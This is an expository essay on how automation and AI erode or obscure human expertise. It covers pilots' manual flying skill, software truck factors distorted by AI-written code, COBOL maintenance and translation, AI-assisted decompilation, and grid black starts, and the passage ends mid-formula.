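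An examiner judged that 78 percent of the pilots met the handling standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 percent were tolerable but notably weaker. Pilots' total flying hours were not significantly related to any measure of their performance. The pilots had flown an average of 25 flights in the previous month but only three extended approaches by hand. Those who had flown more approaches by hand held their speed more steadily on the approach. After allowing for total hours, recent practice accounted for about 19 percent of the differences between pilots on this measure.

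The evidence for Ebbatson's conclusion that recent practice matters more than practice accumulated over a career is weaker than it looks. He found 12 significant links between recent practice and either more accurate flying or smoother use of the controls, compared with six for long-term experience of flying by hand. But his p-values imply that he used a one-sided test for recent practice, which makes significance easier to reach, and a two-sided test for long-term experience. With a two-sided test for both, only five of the 12 links remain significant. One of those five is the link between recent practice and speed control, whereas long-term experience had no significant link with how closely pilots kept to their speed or path.

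Pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand, so better pilots may do it more. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites earlier descriptions of a vicious circle in which pilots with few chances to fly by hand lose confidence and come to prefer the automation. Pilots Ebbatson interviewed described a similar "catch 22" in which switching the automation off might take them outside the limits and add to their workload, but leaving it on might let their skills fade.

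*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) avoided much of this problem by comparing pilots whose routes determined how often they landed. A European airline's rostering department picked 126 of its pilots at random from four groups. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, gives the pilots' backgrounds.

| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Average landings in the past 30 days | Average years since flight school |
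|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, after the autopilot and flight director had failed eight minutes before touchdown. Both short-haul groups kept closer to the ideal path than the long-haul groups, even though the long-haul captains had the most total experience. Rank made little difference. Whether a pilot flew short or long routes predicted performance better than any other factor.

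The two fleets also flew different aircraft, the short-haul pilots an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the much larger A340. Airbus designed them to handle alike, so Haslbeck and colleagues expect pilots to control both with similar precision, but they acknowledge that the aircraft could explain part of the gap. Because almost all the short-haul pilots landed often and almost all the long-haul pilots landed rarely, the study cannot fully separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft. In the second analysis, long-haul pilots more often let a small, steady deviation stand instead of correcting it repeatedly. Some may have been unable to fly more accurately, and others may have accepted a slightly inaccurate path despite instructions to minimise deviations.

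Other evidence supports the same conclusion but adds less. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Like Casner's test, his is weakened by the lack of earlier scores. In Ebbatson's survey, 77 percent of pilots thought automation had eroded their handling skills. This agrees with the tests but is only opinion.

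A more recent experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), tested pilots who had stopped flying altogether. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* compared eight current pilots with eight who had been away for six to 12 months and eight who had been away for one to two years, all on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Knowledge of how the automated systems work and interact seemed to fade more easily than other knowledge. Skill in gathering and combining information also seemed vulnerable, but planning and communication held up better. These findings are tentative because each group had only eight people, and Lubold and colleagues add that time away did not explain all the differences. Still, the finding about the automated systems suggests that a lapsed pilot may need retraining in how to supervise the automation as well as in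 how to fly without it.

### What accident investigators found

Accidents can show whether weak flying skill matters outside a simulator. In the clearest example from Ebbatson's thesis, the pilots of an Airbus A321 chose to fly an approach to East Midlands Airport in England by hand in good weather. They forgot to select the mode that would have told them when to descend, and ended up slightly too high. They should have had enough distance left to correct this, but the pilot could not settle the aircraft on its path and let it get too slow. It landed hard and struck its tail on the runway. UK investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

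Two better-known accidents are harder to interpret. On 1 June 2009, Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. After ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Valid speed readings first returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft fell for more than three minutes.

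The French investigation bureau, the BEA, did blame inappropriate control movements in its 2012 report, but it attributed them partly to the co-pilots never having been trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude. That is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The BEA also said the crew did not understand their situation. Surprise had disrupted their teamwork, the cockpit gave no clear indication that the speed readings disagreed, and the flight director's display may at times have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up. Better manual flying might have prevented the initial climb, but recovery depended on someone realising that the aircraft had stalled.

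In Casner's false-airspeed test, which is roughly comparable, the pilots also struggled to work out what was happening, but nearly all lowered the nose when the stall warning went off. They knew they were taking part in an experiment, and many had probably heard about Air France 447, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how a surprised crew would have behaved in 2009.

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. The captain flying it was still training on the 777. While trying to lose height, he selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle. This stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed, and he did not realise it. By the time the crew tried to climb away, the speed had fallen more than 30 knots below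 target and it was too late to avoid the seawall.

In 2014 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the crew's poor management of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of speed and the delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors it listed included the automation's complexity and Boeing's inadequate explanation of it. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB thought more hand-flying of the 777 in training would probably have helped the captain notice the falling speed and add power.

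Haslbeck and colleagues cite both accidents as examples of inadequate manual skill caused by too little recent practice and training. Lack of training is well supported in both cases, but neither investigation showed that the pilots had once been able to handle such a situation and had since lost the ability. Confusion about the state of the automation was central to the Asiana crash. A pilot who believes that the autothrottle is holding the speed will not think to take over, however well he can fly manually. Monitoring the speed would still have saved the aircraft, and monitoring is one of the habits that Casner and colleagues fear automation weakens.

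### How regulators responded

In 2013, before the San Francisco crash, the FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in both training and ordinary flights, as Gan and Gan recount. In September that year it received the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) from a working group that included aircraft manufacturers, airlines, pilots' representatives, researchers and FAA staff. The group had analysed accidents, pilots' own incident reports, and observers' records of ordinary flights. Degraded pilot skills were among its concerns, according to SKYbrary's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2025), and one of its 18 recommendations was to give pilots opportunities to practise flying by hand.

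The FAA had recommended that pilots practice flying by hand, but three years later the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found that it had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient without it. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand. The managers of the Finnish accounting firm similarly offered training but never tested what their staff knew.

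In November 2022 the FAA published detailed guidance on *flight-path management*, which means planning and controlling where an aircraft goes, whether by hand or through automation. EASA's 2025 bulletin is more cautious. It notes that the FAA guidance suggests extensive manual flying may be possible on normal flights, but asks airlines to first assess carefully when pilots can practise safely, given the weather, traffic, workload and crew's experience. Airlines should then use recorded flight data to check whether more manual flying leads to more deviations. The bulletin is not binding, and EASA judged that the problem did not justify a mandatory safety directive.

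Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a talk by Sunjoo Advani, whose company had surveyed training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. About seven of the airlines (30 percent) admitted to knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines said they knew, but Advani questioned this. Data from another airline showed that 25 to 30 percent of pilots used the rudder heavily after switching off the autopilot on approach, which is a sign of poor technique, although their landings were not necessarily bad.

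Some respondents blamed monitoring for the lack of practice. Airlines record flight data and flag unusual deviations, so a slightly untidy approach flown by hand may attract attention that a pilot could avoid by leaving the autopilot on. According to the survey, less experienced pilots also practised less than experienced ones, even though they have more to learn. These are the opinions of a small group of managers, and the numbers don't justify the word "crisis" in the headline. But a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, also found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at basic hand-flying, according to Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study*.

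### Why flying became safer anyway

All this evidence of fading skill comes from a period in which flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell 39-fold while automation took over most of the flying. If lost skill were a serious danger, one might expect to see it in those figures.

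Automation has helped make flying safer. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, whose job was to look for problems with automated systems, wrote that they had "contributed significantly" to aviation's safety record. When it reported in 2013, the accident rate was the lowest ever. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues found that professional pilots in a simulator flew better and had a lower workload with more automation, although they spent less time looking at important flight instruments. Engines, training, weather forecasting and collision warnings also improved over the same decades, so automation did not produce the whole gain in safety.

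Flying can nevertheless become safer while pilots' manual skill fades, because they need that skill on very few flights. Suppose that crews flying entirely by hand would crash ten times per million flights. Automation reduces this to 0.5 crashes per million on flights where it keeps working, but it unexpectedly hands control back to the crew on 100 flights per million. If well-practised crews crash on one in 1,000 of those flights, they add 0.1 crashes, for a total of 0.6 per million. If out-of-practice crews crash on one in 200, they add 0.5, for a total of 1.0 per million.

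These numbers are invented, but they show how both claims can hold. The out-of-practice crews are five times as likely to crash when the automation hands over control, yet their passengers are ten times safer than when crews flew by hand. An airline that looked only at the overall crash rate would correctly conclude that automation had been a great success, but it would not learn that better practice could prevent 40 percent of the remaining crashes.

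The same example shows why practice on passenger flights needs limits. If crews flew one flight in 20 entirely by hand, at the old risk, they would add almost 0.5 crashes per million flights, more than the 0.4 that practice could prevent. Practice in a simulator carries no risk, and real practice in flight should be much less dangerous than in this example, because pilots can choose a quiet approach in good weather and switch the autopilot back on. However, the crew at East Midlands had chosen good weather and still damaged their aircraft, so EASA's caution is reasonable.

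The safety record is therefore strong evidence against giving up automation and against the idea that fading skill has made flying more dangerous overall, but weak evidence that the remaining skill is good enough. Optimists' best reply is that handovers to pilots are becoming rarer and easier as systems improve, so the loss of skill matters less each year. That may be right for aircraft, but it depends on the automation not failing in ways its designers did not foresee.

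### What other fields would have to copy

Pilots still lose skills, but aviation has safeguards against this. Airline pilots must keep passing checks to keep their licences, and simulators can reproduce an engine failure as often as an instructor wants. Few professions do the same, but *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* urges surgeons to adopt the principle by deliberately maintaining their ability to work without AI and testing it from time to time.

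Such checks have to test the relevant skills. Every pilot in Ebbatson's study had just passed a licence check, including the 22 percent whose handling the examiner then found notably weaker. Simulators also cannot fully reproduce fatigue, busy traffic or real surprise. Advani said that simulators teach basic skills but are forgiving, and that pilots build confidence on real flights.

Another advantage of aviation is that pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially, and flight recorders preserve what happened when they don't. The working group could therefore study errors that had hurt nobody. When staff at a law firm or a software company accept a wrong answer from an AI, there may be no record that anyone made a mistake. Flying is also easier to score than most professional work, since it is possible to measure whether a pilot is within 300 feet of the assigned altitude.

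Every airliner has two qualified pilots in the cockpit, which is the protection most relevant to dependence on a few experts. If the autopilot disconnects, one can fly while the other works on the problem. By contrast, when the UK's flight-plan software failed, the engineer who might have restarted it was 90 minutes away. However much automation improves, an airline cannot let the number of people able to take over fall to one. But a second pilot does not guarantee a recovery. Both co-pilots on Air France 447 missed the stall, and Asiana 214 crashed with an instructor sitting beside the captain.

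Manufacturers and airlines have explored flying with fewer pilots. One proposal, *extended minimum-crew operations*, would let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Europe's aviation regulator studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show it to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the captain was resting and two other pilots were in the cockpit. In a crew of two with one resting, the other would have faced the failure alone.

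## Who still understands old software

In 1994 someone who worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked readers of the Python mailing list to imagine that Guido van Rossum, the programming language's creator, had died unexpectedly. The writer had just left a meeting where people objected to using Python because it depended on one man. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells the story and notes that Python has long since outgrown that dependence.

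In most fields, one can only guess how many people a system depends on, but software developers use version-control systems, which record who changed each file and when. Researchers use these records to calculate a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of the project with nobody who understands it.

### Calculating a truck factor

The algorithm that Avelino and colleagues designed begins by discarding documentation, images and code that came from other projects. It merges the different names and email addresses that one developer may have used. Then it gives each developer a score for every file they have changed:

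score = 3.293 + 1.098 × created + 0.164 × own changes − 0.321 × ln(1 + others' changes)

"Created" is 1 for the person who first wrote the file and 0 for everyone else. Because of the logarithm (ln), each further change by other people lowers the score by less than the one before. The weights come from earlier experiments on how well developers knew code. A developer counts as an expert on a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file.

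Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it ten times, and Ben has changed it six times. Ana scores 5.41 and Ben 3.51, which is 65 percent of her score, so only Ana is an expert. If Ben had made nine changes, he would have scored 4.00 and Ana 5.29. His score would have been 76 percent of hers, and both would have counted as experts.

An invented project with ten files and four developers shows the rest of the method.

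| Files | Experts |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Ana |
| 4, 5 | Ana and Ben |
| 6, 7 | Ben |
| 8, 9 | Chloe |
| 10 | Dev |

Ana is an expert on five files, more than anyone else, so the algorithm removes her first. This leaves files 1 to 3 without an expert. Ben is an expert on four of the other seven files, more than anyone else who remains, so the algorithm removes him next. Now seven of the ten files have no expert. The algorithm stops because that is more than half, and the truck factor is 2, the number of people removed.

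The result depends heavily on which files the algorithm includes. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues counted the thousands of short installation recipes volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they excluded them. The algorithm also treats every file as equally important and assumes developers never forget the code they wrote. A developer of the programming language Clojure told the researchers that with old enough code "even the original author will have to approach it with essentially fresh eyes".

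### How many projects depend on one person

The largest count comes from World of Code, a census of public version-control records. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026) covers 189.9 million projects and uses a simpler truck factor, the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's commits (recorded sets of changes). When Mockus took every name and email address at face value, 90.15 percent of projects depended on a single developer. After he merged the identities that seemed to belong to the same person, the share rose to 96.48 percent. About 12 million projects had appeared to depend on two or more people only because someone had used more than one address.

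The same confusion can make it look as if someone new took over a file. In more than a quarter of these apparent handovers, the two authors were the same person. Merging author identities still misses some duplicates and sometimes combines two different people.

Nobody relies on most of these projects except their own developers. The census counts a student's homework the same as the Linux operating system, and 84 percent of the projects have only ever had one developer, so their truck factor must be 1. The projects with at least two developers are more informative. Mockus's figures imply that there are about 30 million of them, and that one person made at least half the commits in 78 percent of them.

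Even that includes many abandoned experiments. For software that people demonstrably use, Open Source Security (2025) counted the maintainers of packages on npm, the main library of reusable JavaScript code. About half of the 13,000 packages with more than a million downloads a month had only one maintainer. Avelino and colleagues studied 133 of the most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 34 percent had a truck factor of one and another 31 percent had a truck factor of two.

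| Projects | What counts as depending on one person | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 189.9 million in World of Code | One developer made at least half the commits | 96% |
| Those with at least two developers | One developer made at least half the commits | 78% |
| npm packages with over a million monthly downloads | The package lists one maintainer | About 50% |
| 133 popular GitHub projects | Losing one developer leaves most files without an expert | 34% |

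The four rows use three different measures, which may explain part of the decline. An npm maintainer, for instance, is someone with permission to publish the package, but other people may also understand it. Still, we would expect important projects to attract more people, and the npm count is consistent with that. Single maintainers became rare, at one in ten, only among packages with more than a billion monthly downloads. A third to a half of widely used projects is still a lot, and that range is a much better guide to the risk than 96 percent.

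### What happens when the experts leave

Avelino and colleagues asked the developers whether their results were right. Of the 58 projects that gave a clear answer, 84 percent agreed at least partly that the algorithm had identified their main developers. Only 30 of 57 projects agreed, even partly, that they would be in trouble if they lost those people, and most of those that disagreed said somebody else could take over. At least one project, the Homebrew add-on Homebrew-Cask, had already lost its main author and was fine, which a developer credited to thorough documentation and colleagues willing to teach newcomers.

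*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) tracked 36,464 GitHub projects with at least ten contributors. In about 90 percent of them, every developer in the truck factor (the smallest group whose departure would stall the project) had at some point stopped contributing for a year or more. Only 27 percent of the projects that lost their experts this way found a new expert. In 96 percent of recoveries, a single newcomer was responsible, so the project usually ended up depending on one person again.

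A year without activity can also mean that the software is finished. Most of the losses happened within a project's first three years, when many projects fail for lack of interest rather than lack of expertise. Popular projects lose all their experts less often. Avelino (2018) found that 315 of 1,932, or 16 percent, had done so. According to *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), even popular projects may fail to attract anyone to take over, probably because the job requires time, social skill and knowledge of the subject as well as the ability to program. Some developers in that research thought the truck factor mattered less where a company pays for the work, since it can hire a replacement. But a suitable replacement may not exist, and anyone hired would still have to learn the code.

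### When AI writes the file

All these counts depend on people understanding the code they write. Programmers have always pasted in fragments they did not understand, but until recently somebody usually had to work out what a file should do in order to write it. Now a developer can ask an AI agent for the file and approve the result, and the version-control system will record the developer as the author.

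Suppose that in the invented project an agent wrote files 6, 7 and 8, and Ben and Chloe approved them without reading them. The record still lists Ben and Chloe as experts, so the truck factor is still 2. But nobody understands those three files. If Ana leaves, nobody will understand six of the files, so the true truck factor is 1.

In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and online discussions about *cognitive debt*, the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand. They point out that a gap in one developer's understanding does no harm while a colleague can fill it, but becomes a problem when nobody can. The problem can go unnoticed for a long time because the code works and passes its tests. They selected sources that discuss the problem and did not count how often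 each complaint came up, so the review can't show how common the problem is.

Some teams that don't understand their code have AI debug it, which leaves them understanding even less. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when a bug appears, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". Other participants wanted to check what the agent was going to do before there was too much code to read.

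Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, estimated how far AI could distort the truck factor. They compared GitHub files line by line with the ChatGPT conversations their developers had linked to, and found that the average share of copied code was 39 percent. For 24 leading projects, they then randomly selected some of each developer's files and excluded 39 percent of the developer's added lines in those files from the calculation, as if ChatGPT had written them. Repeating this with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the files produced 120 new truck factors. Of these, 86 were lower than the original, typically by two people, and one was higher.

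The change is modest for large projects. With half of the files affected, the truck factor fell from 604 to 564 for Linux and from 18 to 16 for Microsoft's code editor, while the two smallest truck factors, 3 and 2, did not change. The simulation's main premise, that people learn less from code they copy, was an assumption, and nobody's understanding was tested. The simulation shows how the formula responds to AI-written lines, and the direction of the change was almost certain in advance.

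The scoring formula in this study explains why the drop was small. It includes 0.232 × ln(1 + lines added), so removing 39 percent of the lines lowers a score by about 0.11, however many lines there were. If AI had written 90 percent of the lines, the average score of 2.84 would fall by only about 0.53, leaving more than four-fifths of it. That is hard to believe as an estimate of what somebody who wrote one line in ten knows.

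The choice of formula also changes the truck factor far more than the simulated AI did. Rails, a toolkit for building websites, had a truck factor of 9 in 2016 by the first algorithm and 455 in 2025 by this one. Linux's rose from 57, calculated without the code that runs particular devices, to 604. Some of the increase may be real growth, but an organisation that relies on a single truck factor should know that another respectable method might give a number many times larger.

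### Can the measure be repaired?

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no adjustment can fix the truck factor. When a person merges a module written by an AI, the record looks the same whether they understand all of it, part of it or none of it. In Wheeler's view, subtracting the AI's lines or giving more weight to changes that received a long review would not help, because the record contains no information about who understands the code. Wheeler therefore calls the resulting number "meaningless" and argues that only a test of what people understand can replace it.

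The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the conclusion goes too far. Even if a record is compatible with both full understanding and none, it can make one more likely than the other. Experiments can test whether it does, and one appeared a few months after Wheeler's paper.

For *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) recruited 38 students, academic staff and professional developers, 35 of whom finished. Each of the 35 wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and, without prior warning, asked the participants to find them.

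| | Code they wrote alone | Code they produced with AI | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent on the test | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code written by a stranger. Measured by the share of errors they found, they kept about 60 percent of an author's advantage over a newcomer. If this held generally, being recorded as the author of code would still be evidence of understanding it, and truck factor estimates could be corrected by giving AI-assisted work less weight.

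Oertel and colleagues also found that people who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. A record of how someone used the AI might therefore help show who was engaged. Time spent interacting with the code is additional information that version-control systems don't normally store, though Wheeler treats it as just another way of reweighting authorship. Asking people how well they understand the code also has some value, since participants who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20 percent less time per error. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings reported no difference between the two kinds of code.

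The experiment may overstate how well a name in the record indicates understanding of the code, because its programs were tiny and participants were tested in the same session. The chatbot was also weak by current standards. When the researchers gave it only the task description, it failed one of the three tasks on all ten attempts. Participants therefore often had to correct it or supply more context, and they probably learned something from doing so. Even then, ten admitted checking the AI's code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Today's agents leave much less for a person to do. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with a coding agent remembered and understood their own code substantially less well than students who had used a chatbot. As tools improve, a name in the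 record is likely to become weaker evidence that the person understands the code.

Wheeler's claim therefore probably holds for code that an agent wrote and nobody read, but not for AI-assisted code in general. A working repair would also need evidence from people, as Wheeler asks. Someone would have to test a sample of developers on a sample of files to find out how much credit AI-assisted work deserves, and repeat the test as the tools change.

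Wheeler predicts that on projects with a lot of AI-written code, a measure of a team's understanding will predict how well it fixes unfamiliar breakdowns, but the truck factor will not. Wheeler says nobody can test this until there is a way to measure a whole team's understanding. However, researchers could already test the part about the truck factor by checking whether projects with high truck factors repair faults sooner, and whether that link has weakened as AI use has grown. They would first have to show that the link existed, because Avelino and colleagues checked their truck factors against developers' opinions, not repair times.

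### COBOL and the people who maintain it

The oldest software still in use may have no version-control record, or everyone named in the record may have retired. Much of this *legacy code* is in COBOL, a language that a committee designed in 1959 for business records such as payrolls and accounts.

In *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described government systems that depend on COBOL. The Department of Veterans Affairs used COBOL programs about 50 years old to track veterans' benefit claims. The Department of Justice used COBOL and the newer language Java to track prison inmates. The Social Security Administration, which has more than 60 million lines of COBOL, told the auditors that it had rehired retired employees to maintain the code. Norsk Hydro and Ford also turned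 to such people in response to a particular problem, but the Social Security Administration needed them for routine upkeep.

Banks have also relied on veteran programmers. In 2017 Reuters profiled Bill Hinshaw, a 75-year-old programmer in Texas whose company, COBOL Cowboys, found work for others of his generation. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia instead replaced its core software, which took five years and cost more than a billion Australian dollars, according to the same article.

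New Jersey's public appeal for COBOL programmers became a standard example of what happens when experts in old software disappear. In April 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses and unemployment claims rose sharply, Governor Phil Murphy asked for volunteers who knew the language because the state's benefits system was more than 40 years old. IBM and the Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, soon set up a forum where COBOL programmers could offer help.

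But the fault may have been in the website where people filed their claims, which was written in Java. In *Built to Last* (2020), an article in Logic magazine, the historian Mar Hicks reports that this website caused the errors and delays, while the COBOL programs that processed the claims kept working. Hicks blames the shortage of people to maintain such systems on years of underinvestment, not on the age of the language.

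Other evidence suggests that states with old systems did serve people worse. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, the economist Michael Navarrete compared states that used COBOL to process unemployment claims with states that did not. Delays grew more in the COBOL states, and credit and debit card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more. This does not contradict Hicks, because COBOL here is a marker for a system that a state has not modernised. Such a state may also have an overloaded website, too few staff and nobody free to add the new rules that Congress passed that spring. The study shows that old systems can do damage in a crisis, but it can't show how much of the damage came from a lack of COBOL programmers.

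### Where the COBOL figures come from

Articles about COBOL tend to repeat the same few statistics. The language supposedly runs 43 percent of banking systems and handles 95 percent of cash machine transactions, with 220 billion lines in existence. Many cite a 2017 graphic by Reuters, which compiled the numbers from industry sources. The line count resembles a much older figure of 200 billion, which writers usually credit to the research company Gartner in 1997, when businesses were checking their software for the year 2000.

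In 2022 the software company Micro Focus put the total at between 775 and 850 billion lines. It had commissioned a survey of people who worked with COBOL and scaled up from their answers. Micro Focus sold COBOL tools, so it had an interest in a large number. The world's COBOL is unlikely to have more than tripled in five years, so the gap between the two estimates mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the total.

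Claims about the workforce are also poorly supported. Writers often put the average COBOL programmer's age at 55 or 60. Computerworld ran one of the few surveys with published details in 2012, with 357 respondents from IT departments. Half said that their COBOL staff had an average age of 45 or more, but only 22 percent said 55 or more. Those still working are now 14 years older, and nobody has counted the younger people who have joined them. US employment statistics don't list COBOL programmers separately.

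The companies that supply the alarming figures often sell replacements for COBOL, training in it or tools to maintain it. There is still evidence of a shortage, since the auditors found agencies paying to bring people out of retirement. But nobody can give a truck factor for the software behind most banks, because the code and staff lists are private. World of Code can count developers only on public projects, of which it covers 189.9 million, most of them unimportant. Each bank could do its own count by checking who last changed each critical program and whether that person still works there.

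### What AI can do with old code

AI could reduce this dependence by translating old programs into a language that more people know. Since 2023, IBM has sold an AI tool that converts COBOL to Java, and other AI companies have followed. When Anthropic promoted its coding agent for modernising COBOL in February 2026, IBM's shares fell about 13 percent in a day. The drop reflected investors' expectations and is not evidence that any bank had stopped using its mainframe.

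The translation has to preserve details that the original programmers may never have written down. Suppose a program divides $2.00 by 3 and stores the answer in a field with two decimal places. COBOL drops the remaining digits and stores 0.66, unless the programmer specified rounding. A Java version that rounds would store 0.67. On a million accounts, the difference is $10,000. Engineers can catch this by running both programs on the same data and comparing the results, so they can check a translation without understanding it. But the comparison covers only the cases they try, and they can't learn from it whether dropping the digits was a legal requirement, a deliberate choice or a mistake. Machine-checked proofs could extend the comparison to every input, but engineers still wouldn't know why the program drops the digits.

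Explaining old code may help more than translating it. The investment bank Morgan Stanley built a tool called DevGen.AI that describes in plain English what legacy code, including COBOL, does. Its developers then use the descriptions to write a modern version. In June 2025 the bank told the Wall Street Journal that the tool had processed nine million lines in about five months and saved 280,000 hours of work. These self-reported figures don't show how many old systems the bank has retired or how well its developers now understand them. Still, newcomers can study a description in English, and any veterans who remain can correct it.

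It is less clear how much people learn when AI reads the code for them. In a study by Qiao and colleagues, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, 15 developers worked on a program they had not written, as is usual with legacy code. An AI assistant improved their performance but not their understanding of the program. Developers who frequently checked the AI's work understood the program better, but with so few participants, this may only mean that more careful developers both check more and understand more. How much people learn probably depends on whether they ask the AI to explain the code or just to change it, as with the programmers learning a new Python library.

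A translated system also starts with a misleading record of authorship. If one engineer commits ten thousand files that an AI has converted to Java, the truck-factor algorithm will count that engineer as the creator of all of them, whereas the old COBOL had authors who once knew why it worked. More people can read the new code, which helps, but the organisation still has to ensure that some of them do.

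### Rebuilding lost source code

Video games provide the most striking evidence that AI can recover knowledge nobody has. Programmers write a game in human-readable source code, which a program called a compiler turns into machine instructions. Players receive only the instructions, without the names, comments and structure that made the code intelligible, and the company may have lost the source code or kept it secret. Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old games by hand, a process called decompilation, and a single game could take a team of volunteers years.

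By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of old software. TechSpot explains in *Decompilation on Steroids* that this work suits AI agents because they can check it automatically against the original. In the strictest form, the rebuilt source code must produce exactly the same machine instructions as the original when compiled with the same compiler. An agent can keep revising and comparing until every byte matches, without an expert to judge its progress.

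A company that has lost the source code of an old but essential program could benefit in the same way. For decades its only options were to leave the program alone or replace it without knowing exactly what it did. Matching instructions are also stronger evidence than a batch of test cases, because identical programs behave identically on every input. But a match doesn't show that the names and explanations the AI adds are correct, since the bytes would still match if an agent labeled a tax calculation as a discount.

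*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, a 404 Media article, reported that decomp.dev, a hobbyist site for decompilation projects, announced on 15 October 2026 that it was closing and said that AI had broken the community side of the work. This is one group's account of its own decline, and the volunteers still have their skills for now. But beginners had learned by working on small pieces of a game alongside people who knew more. If an AI agent finishes those pieces overnight, a newcomer has little reason to spend months on them and nobody to learn from.

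Whether that matters depends on what the community was for. If the aim was to have the source code, AI has achieved it faster and for many more games. But volunteers who can read machine instructions are also useful when an AI cannot finish a file or explains it in a plausible but wrong way. A company with a lost program may want one of them to check the result, but it no longer knows where to find them, as it once would have.

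## Grid operators and the ability to restore power by hand

No published study has measured a fall in grid operators' skill because of AI. The concern rests on official warnings and on analogy with pilots and other professionals. It still deserves attention because restarting a blacked-out power grid takes skills that operators rarely use, and a mistake can cut power again to everyone already reconnected.

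### What a control-room operator does

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generators must produce almost exactly what customers use from second to second. If they produce too little, they slow down, and the grid's frequency drops below its target of 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe or 60 in North America. Conventional software has corrected small imbalances automatically for decades. Operators handle what the software cannot. They keep voltages within limits, make sure the grid could survive the sudden loss of a line or power station, and decide when crews can take equipment out of service. They monitor and control the grid through software that gathers measurements from substations and sends commands to circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines.

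Grid operators may not notice when their alarm software fails. On 14 August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The US–Canada task force that investigated found that the utility's operators did not realise this for more than an hour, while one line after another failed. About 50 million people lost power. The operators had lost awareness of the grid's condition rather than skill, but the task force also called for better training and certification.

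### How a black start works

A *black start* restarts a grid after a total blackout without power from outside. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so operators begin with units that need almost none, such as hydroelectric stations, or gas turbines started by a diesel generator or battery. They then send power along a chosen route to start a larger station. Nuclear stations are a high priority for receiving power, so that their cooling systems don't have to rely on emergency generators.

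Energising the route is harder than flipping a switch. A long line with nobody drawing power from it pushes its own voltage up. For an ideal line without losses, the voltage at the far end is

far-end voltage = near-end voltage ÷ cos(360° × length ÷ wavelength)

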